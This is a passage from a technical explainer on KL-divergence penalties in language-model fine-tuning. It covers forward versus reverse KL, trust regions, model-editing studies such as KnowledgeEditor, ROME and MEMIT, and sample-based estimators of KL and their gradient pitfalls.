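Instead of charging for divergence, one can forbid more than a fixed amount of it: maximise the average reward, subject to KL(tuned || reference) ≤ m. The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a number β that prices any breach of the limit:

average reward − β · ( KL(tuned || reference) − m )

For a given β, the term βm is a constant, so the best distribution is the same p* as before. We then find the β at which the divergence of p* is exactly the m nats allowed. In the example, a limit of 2.09 nats gives the same answer as a penalty with β = 0.2. The multiplier β is also the rate at which the average reward rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit slightly from 2.09 nats would add about 0.2 to the average reward per extra nat. At 4.61 nats, which is ln 100, the model can give answer C every time, so a looser limit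 changes nothing and its multiplier is zero.

A developer can set a limit on the divergence and then find the penalty weight β that keeps the model within it. If the developer fixes β instead, the resulting divergence depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues combined the two approaches by choosing a target divergence and adjusting β during training to reach it.

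### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for p* as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results. In this interpretation, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) corresponds to the probability of the evidence, and p* is the posterior.

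In the example, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves p* unchanged and, at β = 0.2, makes exp(r/β) equal to 1 for C and 0.0067 for A and B. If the reference model generates answers and we keep each one with that probability, 60% of the answers we keep are C, exactly as in p*. This filtering reaches the optimum without changing any weights, but it keeps only one answer in 60. Fine-tuning is meant to produce the same distribution without generating and discarding so many answers.

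Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stabilise training. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also conclude that choosing the target distribution and reaching it are separate problems, so a bad result can come from a poor target or from poor training towards a good one.

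They also argue that the method works because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Reward maximisation without a penalty degenerates, they say, while methods that train towards a target distribution work well without maximising a reward. The claim about degeneration is weaker now than it was in 2022. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance with no penalty (β = 0).

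One objection is that a user who asks for a translation wants the best one, not a sample from a varied distribution. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. These are good reasons to care about distributions, but weaker reasons to prefer the reference model's distribution in particular.

They acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β and does not yet explain other researchers' observation that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for p* does give that relationship if the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimum raises the average reward by σ · √(2 · KL). However, this describes the best distribution at each β, and a model partway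 through training need not match any of them.

### What each direction penalises

Reverse KL rises most when fine-tuning introduces new answers, and forward KL rises most when fine-tuning removes existing ones. The derivative with respect to a token's logit shows how strongly each penalty pulls that token back. For forward KL, the derivative is the tuned probability minus the reference probability. For reverse KL, it is the tuned probability times the difference between the token's log ratio (tuned to reference) and the whole divergence.

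The model described earlier gave "unsure" a probability of 0.25 before fine-tuning and 0.01 afterwards. Forward KL pushes the logit of "unsure" back up with a strength of 0.24, but reverse KL pushes with a strength of only 0.035, because the tuned model almost never gives that answer. If the before and after distributions were swapped, so that fine-tuning raised "unsure" from 0.01 to 0.25, forward KL would push the logit down with the same strength of 0.24, and reverse KL with a strength of 0.65.

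The two penalties also have different optima. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the one for forward KL:

p(y) = β · p_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

Here λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves both versions for rewards of 0 and 1. Applied to the example, its formulas give these probabilities for the rewarded answer C:

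| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.99 |

With a large β, the forward penalty lets C's probability rise further than the reverse penalty does, because making a rare answer common adds little to a penalty averaged over the reference model's outputs. With a small β, the forward penalty keeps far more probability on A and B. As β falls, their combined probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse penalty. The same β does not give the two penalties the same strength, so the table cannot show which is better.

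### "Mode-seeking" and "mode-covering"

Many papers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The labels come from fitting a simple model to a complicated target. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) describes fitting a single bell curve to a target with several well-separated peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across all the peaks and the improbable regions between them. The results differ because one bell curve cannot match the target. A model flexible enough to match it would reach the same solution with either form of KL.

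A penalty towards a reference model is a different problem, because the reward also shapes the target. In the example with β = 1, the supposedly mode-seeking reverse KL keeps all three answers close to their old probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the variety of answers at the optimum depends mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. If A and C both earn a reward of 1, the ratio of their probabilities stays at 70 to 1 under either penalty, so C never exceeds 1.4% of answers, however small β is. If two answers start out equally probable but earn 1.0 and 0.9, a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.01 makes the higher-reward answer 22,026 times as probable as the other.

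A forward penalty does not guarantee coverage either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, at the optimum, the total probability of all answers except the best is at most β divided by the reward gap between the best answer and the second best. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.01, this limit is 1%.

The labels can also mislead about forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directions of KL divergence in a simulation where one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents a new task. Supervised learning minimises the forward divergence between the training target and the tuned model. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse, although Lambert notes that this is exact only with the KL penalty switched on.

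When the model was a single bell curve and learned the new task to the same level, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as expected from their labels. When the model had two peaks, it lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the second case. That is plausible, but giving each skill a separate peak greatly simplifies a network whose skills share weights.

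Experiments with language models do not settle which direction makes the better penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, first on mathematics and then on chat. On a scale where 0 is the mathematics score after chat training without a penalty and 100 is the score before chat training, the middle-sized model scored 73 with a forward penalty and 26 with a reverse one. The smallest scored 71 and 68. The largest scored 45 with the forward penalty, but did worse with the reverse penalty than with none. The formula for the optimum does not predict that last result, so it may reflect how the training run estimated or applied the penalty as well as its direction.

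*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking for improving mathematical reasoning in a Qwen3 model. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. The two results are compatible because one measures how much of an old skill the model keeps and the other measures how well it learns a new one.

### How a trust region differs

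A trust region limits how far each update moves the model from the version just before it, while a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model limits the total movement since fine-tuning began. Both can measure this movement with KL divergence.

Suppose each update in the example maximises the reward minus a reverse KL penalty with β = 1, measured from the previous version of the model. Each update then multiplies the odds of C by 2.7. The first raises the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.03, and no update moves the model more than 0.13 nats from the previous version. After ten updates, C has a probability of 0.996 and the model is 4.56 nats from the original, the same result as training once with β = 0.1. If the penalty were measured from the original model instead, the probability of C would stay at 0.03 however long training continued.

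Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, limits updates by clipping. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a version in which a token in a good answer stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by more than 28% since the model generated the batch, and a token in a bad answer does so once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The comparison restarts with each batch, so clipping steadies training but does not limit total drift. Developers often combine clipping with a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

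Some methods keep the penalty but change the reference model during training, so they do not hold the model near its original behaviour indefinitely. Liu and colleagues' ProRL periodically resets the reference model, which allows further drift after each reset. *EMA Policy Gradient* measures divergence from a moving average of the model's past weights, so the reference follows the model with a lag.

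The terminology varies. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* calls the penalty towards a reference policy a trust-region formulation, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference distribution as both a prior and a trust region. Whether a method limits total drift depends on whether its reference model stays fixed throughout training, not on its name.

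## An experiment comparing limits on weights with limits on outputs

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained the same editing system twice, once with a limit on the change in weights and once with a limit on the change in outputs. With the output limit, the edited models kept about 98% of the answers that the edit should not have changed, compared with fewer than half with the weight limit. The study is dated, since it used BERT, with 110 million weights, and BART, with 139 million. It is still a useful test, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some later work has drawn from it.

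### Changing one answer

Model editing means changing a trained model's answer to a particular question without retraining it. In one of De Cao and colleagues' examples, BART answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. An editor should change this answer to "Windhoek" for that question and rephrasings of it, and avoid any other change to the model's answers, which is called behavioural drift.

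The experiment used two tasks. In fact-checking, BERT labelled claims true or false from memory, and each edit flipped one label. In question answering, BART wrote a short answer, and each edit replaced it with one of the model's own lower-ranked answers. Many edits therefore introduced an error on purpose, and the unedited models were only 77.1% accurate on the claims and 22.1% on the questions. For this reason, the main measure of drift compared the edited model's answers with the original model's answers, whether or not those were correct.

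### KnowledgeEditor

The editing system, KnowledgeEditor, is a second network trained to change the weights of the first. Its inputs are the question, the old answer, the new answer and the gradient for the new answer, which gives the direction ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights. It then produces a change to each weight matrix in a single step. It rescales every entry of the gradient, adds an offset, and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, so it can leave some matrices almost unchanged. It builds the scaling factors from pairs of vectors, which limits its size, but it still had 54 million weights for BERT and 67 million for BART, about half as many as the models it edited.

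KnowledgeEditor is trained on thousands of edits to minimise the loss on the new answer, subject to a limit on the average KL(original || edited) over other inputs. This is the forward KL, which weights errors by the original model's probabilities, so it penalises losing old answers more than gaining new ones. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. BART has too many possible answers to list, so De Cao and colleagues computed the divergence over a few probable ones.

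The limit, or margin, is hard to choose in advance. If it starts too tight, the editor may never learn to make edits. De Cao and colleagues began with a loose margin and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded on validation data. The margin fell from 0.1 to 0.001 nats for fact-checking, and from 0.001 to 0.00001 nats for question answering. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.001 nats means that the probability of "true" changes by at most 2.2 percentage points on average, though it can change by much more for a few claims.

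For comparison, they trained the same editor with a limit on the L2 distance between the old and new weights instead of the KL constraint.

### Results for the two constraints

With the KL constraint, the edited models retained 98.14% of their other predictions in fact-checking and 98.73% in question answering, while with the L2 limit they retained 45.10% and 46.66%. The L2 version made slightly more of the requested edits, 99.10% in both tasks, compared with 98.80% and 94.65% for the KL version.

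The L2 version kept 45.10% of its predictions, less than the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. Its accuracy on the claims fell from 77.1% to about 50%, a relative drop of 35%. A model that gave the newly requested label to every claim would produce similar figures, provided its earlier labels were split roughly evenly. The L2 version also applied its edits to 99.01% of paraphrases, which fits the explanation that it may have learned to shift all the labels in one direction instead of changing one fact.

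De Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to the constraint, which keeps the weights close to the original without keeping the function close. Training an editor probably makes this worse. An editor that must change answers within a fixed weight distance does best by moving the weights in the directions that most affect the outputs, and the L2 limit does not penalise changes to the answers to other questions.

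The KL version seems to have moved the weights in different directions. Its updates were nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with a cosine similarity of about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for ordinary fine-tuning (1 would mean the same direction). This fits the idea that the direction of a weight change matters more than its length, although De Cao and colleagues point out that cosine similarity may mean little in a space with so many dimensions.

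### Weight limits on ordinary fine-tuning

De Cao and colleagues also tested an existing weight limit, and it did far better than their own. It came from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), in which Zhu, Rawat and colleagues wanted to fine-tune a model on new facts while limiting any rise in its loss on all the others. Limiting the loss directly would have meant running the model on the other facts throughout training, so they limited the weights instead, reasoning that the loss changes little close to the starting point. They tried L2 and L-infinity limits and found L-infinity more stable. Whenever a training step takes a weight past the limit, the algorithm moves it back to the limit.

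In tests by Zhu and colleagues, this limit prevented most of the forgetting when there were few new facts. A BERT model that answered 50.50% of test questions correctly learned 32 altered facts, with training confined to its last block of layers. Without a limit, it got 82.50% of the altered facts right, but its accuracy on the rest fell to 1.12%. With the limit, it got 77.84% of the altered facts and 43.40% of the rest right. Larger edits were harder, and with 512 altered facts and training confined to the first block, the two scores were 72.85% and 21.06%. Zhu and colleagues chose the size of the limit that gave the best average of the two scores. They warn that a limit that is too small prevents learning, while one that is too large doesn't prevent forgetting.

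De Cao and colleagues tried five sizes of L-infinity limit and kept the best. They also ran fine-tuning without a limit, stopping when the answer changed or after 100 steps.

| Method | Fact-checking: edits made | Other answers kept | Paraphrases changed | Question answering: edits made | Other answers kept | Paraphrases changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit | 98.80% | 98.14% | 82.69% | 94.65% | 98.73% | 92.06% |
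| KnowledgeEditor, L2 limit | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.01% | 99.10% | 46.66% | 99.24% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 86.95% | 95.58% | 100% | 67.55% | 98.84% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, L-infinity limit | 100% | 94.07% | 83.30% | 80.65% | 95.56% | 79.38% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.44% | 42.24% | 98.68% | 91.43% | 93.59% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer, L-infinity limit | 100% | 99.44% | 40.30% | 81.44% | 92.86% | 78.21% |

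With all layers trainable, the L-infinity limit raised retention from 86.95% to 94.07% in fact-checking, and every edit still succeeded. In question answering it raised retention from 67.55% to 95.56%, but about a fifth of the edits failed. Tuning only the first layer also preserved many of the other answers, even without a numerical limit. In fact-checking it preserved more of them than KnowledgeEditor did, but fewer than half of the paraphrases changed along with the edited claim, because the model had learned to respond to one wording.

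KnowledgeEditor with the KL constraint still has the best overall record. When De Cao and colleagues let it repeat an edit until the answer changed, it made 99.23% of the question-answering edits and kept 97.79% of the other answers, beating the L-infinity limit on both measures. The study therefore shows that an L2 limit fails for a learned editor, but not that every weight limit fails. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) overstates the result by citing the study as evidence that limits on weight distance cannot prevent significant damage when fine-tuning on a single example. In the table's fine-tuning results, the limit prevented most of the damage, but caused more edits to fail on one of the two tasks.

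### What a matched comparison would need

The two versions of KnowledgeEditor limit different quantities, but they also differ in how strict the limits are. De Cao and colleagues give the margins for the KL constraint but not for the L2 constraint. A tight enough L2 limit would preserve nearly every answer, but some edits would fail. The L2 version's 99.10% success rate suggests that its limit was loose. A fair test would run each constraint at many strengths and compare how many answers each preserves at the same rate of successful edits.

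The editor trained with the KL constraint also received more information, because computing that constraint requires other inputs and the original model's outputs on them. The L2 constraint requires neither. This extra data may explain some of the gap. A result from Zhu and colleagues hints that data alone is not enough. When they mixed unaltered facts into each training batch and kept the weight limit, the best accuracy on old facts rose only from 43.40% to 46.47%, and accuracy on new facts fell from 77.84% to 74.31%. But they trained on correct answers, which carry less information than the original model's full output distribution.

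Plain L2 distance is also a weak baseline. A better test would use a weight limit that accounts for how sensitive the model is to changes in each weight, as elastic weight consolidation does. Zhu and colleagues mention a version based on the Fisher information that might work better but would require more computation.

Counting retained answers can also miss large changes in the model's outputs, because the probability of "true" can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. Measuring KL on fresh inputs would detect this, but it would also favour an editor trained on KL, so a fair test needs other measures as well. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design for this part of the experiment. It measures KL(before || after) on random text, checks other contexts in which the edited words are still the right continuation, and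 runs general benchmarks, with the same test inputs for every method.

Mitchell and colleagues ran a narrower but cleaner test of how adding a KL penalty affects otherwise similar fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on a single ten-token continuation of a passage, then measured the rise in perplexity on other text and edit success, including on shortened versions of the passage.

| Model | Edit success without KL | Edit success with KL | Rise in perplexity without KL | Rise in perplexity with KL |
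|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 29% | 17% | 0.938 | 0.059 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 55% | 40% | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 80% | 36% | 0.125 | 0.109 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage in two of the three models, but fewer edits succeeded in all three. It worked poorly for GPT-J, where it reduced the damage only slightly and more than half of the successful edits were lost. On question answering and fact-checking, accuracy on other inputs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points with or without the penalty, so those tests could not show any benefit. The experiment did not include a limit on weights, so its results can't be used to judge whether limiting weights or limiting outputs works better.

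### KL terms in later editors

Mitchell and colleagues' editor, MEND, also learns to turn a gradient into a weight change. Its training loss is 0.1 times the loss on the new answer plus KL(original || edited) on a randomly chosen input, computed token by token along existing text. MEND edited GPT-J with 88% success and raised its perplexity by only 0.031, so a learned editor with a KL term avoided most of the trade-off seen in fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

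However, random inputs are an easy test. After MEND edited a model to output Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model still matched the Mustang with Ford and the Model S with Tesla, but it now matched the F-150 and the Golf with Opel. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison inputs were not challenging enough to prevent such errors.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, measured this kind of spillover. They inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and tested it on neighbours, other subjects for which the old answer was still true. The unedited model preferred the true answer to the inserted one for 78.1% of neighbours. After edits by KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both trained with KL terms, the figures were 30.9% and 37.9%. Retraining the editors on the same kind of false statement lowered these figures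 to 6.9% and 5.5%. When one layer was fine-tuned with an L-infinity limit, the figure was 70.3%, compared with 40.4% without the limit.

This reverses De Cao and colleagues' ranking, which shows how much the ranking depends on the test questions. On randomly chosen unrelated questions, Meng and colleagues found that every editor scored within about one point of the unedited model, and they concluded that such questions are not a sensitive measure of damage. The reversal doesn't show that weight limits are better, because the fine-tuned model applied the new fact to only 48.7% of paraphrases, while the retrained editors reached more than 95%.

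Their own editor, ROME, uses KL for a much smaller job. It treats one layer of the network as a table that maps subjects to stored information. It first searches for an output vector for that layer that makes the new fact probable, while penalising KL(edited || original) on a single prompt, the subject's name followed by "is a". The penalty is meant to keep an edit to one property from changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. It doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

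The second step, which writes the vector into the weights, protects other subjects. Among all the weight changes that produce the vector, ROME chooses the one that least alters the layer's outputs on a sample of 100,000 token positions from Wikipedia. Like K-FAC, which uses a description of a layer's inputs, ROME weights each change by its effect, but only within one layer. Its limit therefore differs from both a plain weight limit and a limit on the model's final outputs. ROME kept the neighbour score at 75.4% and applied new facts to 96.4% of paraphrases, a better combination than any other method in the comparison.

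MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of edits at once, and its published objective has no KL term. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) search for the new vector using only the probability of the new fact, and in GPT-J they cap the length of the change at three-quarters of the original vector's length. They spread the edit over several layers, citing Zhu and colleagues' observation that smaller weight changes are more robust. A separate coefficient sets how much the old associations count. As with a penalty coefficient, raising it preserves more of the original behaviour but makes fewer edits succeed. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, 98.9% of the new facts were more probable than the old ones, and the neighbour score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning with weight decay made 99.4% of the new facts more probable than the old ones, but its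 neighbour score was 46.9% and its text became highly repetitive.

### Drift after many edits

Edits made one after another do more damage than one large batch, because each starts from a model that the previous ones have changed. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested this with medical facts. Llama models edited repeatedly with MEMIT scored 0.0 on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. AlphaEdit, a newer method, preserved most general abilities after 100 successive edits.

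The newer editors mostly restrict the weight update. According to *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), RECT penalises excessive changes, PRUNE limits how strongly the edited matrix can amplify small disturbances, and AlphaEdit allows changes only in directions that should not affect unrelated knowledge. AlphaEdit differs most from De Cao and colleagues' L2 limit, because it restricts the direction of a change and not just its length.

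The size of a weight change still matters in some cases. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a revised version of ROME whose updates have about a tenth of the original's L2 norm. The revised version made 5,000 successive edits without a collapse, whereas the original failed within 100. An unusually large weight change can therefore be a useful warning sign, but small changes aren't necessarily safe, since the revised version's performance on other tasks still declined slowly as the edits accumulated.

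*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that AlphaEdit withstands more edits than the older methods, but that general abilities eventually collapse under it too. The paper's explanation is that AlphaEdit protects directions linked to stored facts, while successive edits mainly disturb those linked to general abilities. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every editor it tested on an eight-billion-weight Llama model got worse over a long run of edits, though at different points.

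Even after an edit changes a model's answers to ordinary prompts, much of the old knowledge can remain in the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 input vectors to bring back edited models' original answers without changing their weights. Across three models and five editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of questions about facts not used to train it. A prefix made of ordinary text restored 49%.

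## Estimating the divergence over sequences from samples

The KL divergence over sequences is a sum with one term for every possible answer. BART, the question-answering model that De Cao and colleagues edited, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ terms for strings of length 20 alone, and infinitely many if answers can have any length. The sum can be computed efficiently for some very simple probabilistic models of text, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, argue that we should not expect an efficient method for neural networks. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence from a sample of answers.

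### The chain rule

The log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, and averaging it over answers gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P || Q) = E_{y∼P} [ Σ_t KL( P(· | y₁…y_{t−1}) || Q(· | y₁…y_{t−1}) ) ]

The sequence-level divergence is the expected sum of the token-level divergences along answers drawn from the first distribution. The tuned model generates the prefixes (the tokens before each position) for reverse KL, and the reference model generates them for forward KL.

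Suppose each answer has two tokens, and the first is A or B. The tuned model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. After A, the tuned model always writes X, while the reference model writes X with probability 1/9. After B, both models always write X. The reverse KL at the first position is 0.511 nats. At the second position, it is ln 9, or 2.197, after A and zero after B. The sequence-level divergence is therefore 0.511 + 0.5 · 2.197 + 0.5 · 0 = 1.609. Calculating it from whole sequences gives the same result. The tuned model gives AX and BX probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference model gives them 0.1 each, so both log ratios are ln 5, or 1.609.

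For BART, each token-level divergence is a sum of 50,265 terms, which a computer can easily add up. But nobody can compute the average over prefixes exactly, because there are almost as many prefixes as answers.

### Three estimates from one sampled token

The cheapest methods don't even sum over the next token. They record only the probabilities that the two models gave to the token the tuned model actually sampled. In a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020), the lead author of PPO, compared three estimates of this kind. Write r for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the tuned model's (r is no longer the reward):

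k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

At the first position in the example, r is 1.8 if the tuned model samples A and 0.2 if it samples B.

| Estimate | If A | If B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 1.10 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.30 |

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly right. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. But it is noisy, and it can be negative although the divergence never is. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is 0.734 instead of 0.511, so it is biased. The bias shrinks quickly as the two models get closer, because k2's average and the KL divergence have the same quadratic approximation, the one based on the Fisher information matrix.

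k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r under the tuned model is Σ tuned · (reference / tuned), which is the sum of the reference probabilities, or 1. The added term therefore averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise. A term that does this is called a control variate. Since ln r is never more than r − 1, k3 is never negative. Schulman notes that some other multiple of r − 1 would reduce the noise most, but that the best multiple is hard to calculate. In the example it is 1.37, which would give 0.511 from either token.

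Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005 nats, k1 had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Estimating the divergence to within 10% would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. With a true divergence of 0.5 nats, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, and k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

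### Rare tokens and the variance of k3

k3 works badly when fine-tuning has nearly eliminated something the reference model often said. In the earlier three-token example, the probability of "unsure" fell from 0.25 to 0.01, so r is 25 and k3 is 20.8. For "yes" k3 is 0.07, and for "no" it is zero. The average is still 0.258, the correct reverse KL, but about four-fifths of it comes from a token that appears once in a hundred samples. Most small samples miss that token and give an estimate that is much too low. The standard deviation of k3 is 2.06 here, compared with 0.39 for k1.

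Liu and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions differ in their tails. The problem is worse for whole answers, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) estimates the divergence over whole answers from diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. It uses k2 instead of k3 because k3's formula contains an exponential.

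### Summing exactly over the next token

Once a program has sampled a prefix, it can compute the token-level divergence at the next position exactly instead of estimating it from one token. Amini and colleagues do this at every position of each sampled answer and add up the results. This is Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimate remains unbiased by the chain rule, and it can't be negative because none of its terms can be.

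At any one position, k1 varies because the token-level divergence differs between prefixes and because the sampled token's log ratio varies around that divergence. Rao-Blackwellisation removes the second source of variance and leaves the first, so it can't increase the variance at that position.

Amini and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the variance of the total over a whole answer is never higher either. The two-token example is a counterexample. There k1, summed over the answer, is 1.609 for both AX and BX, so its variance is zero. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.511 + 2.197 = 2.708 for AX and 0.511 for BX. Its average is right, but it varies because it removes the first token's noise, which in k1 exactly offset the difference in the second token's terms. The proof fails here because it treats the log ratios at different positions as if they came from independent answers.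 Such an exact offset is contrived, though, and the method did reduce the variance in practice.

Amini and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews and fine-tuned it to write positive ones. They gave it the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews, sampled 4,000 continuations of each, and compared estimates of the reverse KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original.

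| Estimate | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best multiple of r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one sample per prompt, Rao-Blackwellisation reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. This roughly halves the variance, so k1 would need about twice as many samples to be as precise. The control variate did not help, even with the best multiple.

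k3 was far noisier than k1, and for some prompts its variance can be unbounded. The extreme values came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the tuned model almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. Missing rare answers would have the same effect. Since k3 is k1 plus r − 1, an average 0.48 too low means that r averaged about 0.52 in the sample instead of 1.

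They also used both methods in reinforcement learning. Over five runs each, rewards and divergences varied widely when they used the ordinary estimate and less when they used the Rao-Blackwellised one. They then trained 18 models with each method, using penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and picked the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. The Rao-Blackwellised method produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. The experiment used one small model on one simple task, but it suggests that a less noisy penalty gives a better trade-off between reward and divergence.

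The exact sum adds little computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but it needs much more memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* points out that training on the exact sum means storing both models' full distributions at every position, and that current vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. At two bytes per entry, a 10,000-token answer with the smaller vocabulary needs 2.6 gigabytes per model, compared with 20 kilobytes for the sampled tokens alone. Storing probabilities for only the most probable tokens saves memory, but the sum is then no longer exact.

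### A correct value with the wrong gradient

Training follows the gradient of the divergence, not its value. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that a program can estimate the value correctly and still get the gradient wrong. They found this mistake in several open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of well-known methods.

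The tuned model's weights affect the reverse KL in two ways. They change the log ratio for each answer, and they change how often the model gives that answer. For any unbiased estimate k, the gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E[ k · ∇ln p(y) ] + E[ ∇k ]

Here p(y) is the tuned model's probability of the sampled answer, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The first part accounts for the change in which answers the model gives, and the second for the change in the estimate for a fixed answer.

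A program gets a different part of the gradient depending on where it puts the estimate. If it subtracts the estimate from the reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm treats the estimate as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇ln p(y), which gives the first part. If it adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed and gives only the second part.

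Consider again the first token of the example, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for the tuned model and 0.9 and 0.1 for the reference model. The true derivative of the reverse KL with respect to A's logit is −0.549, so raising the logit reduces the divergence. The three estimates give these average derivatives:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.549 | 0 | −0.549 |
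| k2 | −0.281 | −0.549 | −0.830 |
| k3 | −0.149 | −0.400 | −0.549 |

k1 is correct in the reward and useless in the loss. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the tuned weights, so they disappear when the program differentiates k1. What remains pushes A's logit down by 0.5 when the model samples A and up by 0.5 when it samples B. That is noise with an average of zero. k2 is the reverse case, since its value is biased but its gradient in the loss is exactly right. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same expected gradient when training is on-policy.

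In the loss, k3 gives a gradient of −0.400, the derivative of the forward KL (0.5 − 0.9). Training with it therefore leads towards the optimum for a forward penalty, even if the developer intended a reverse one. Tang and Munos, who call the forward direction "reverse", describe the effect as incidental because it comes entirely from the control variate, r − 1. Doubling the coefficient on r − 1 leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but doubles the strength of the penalty.

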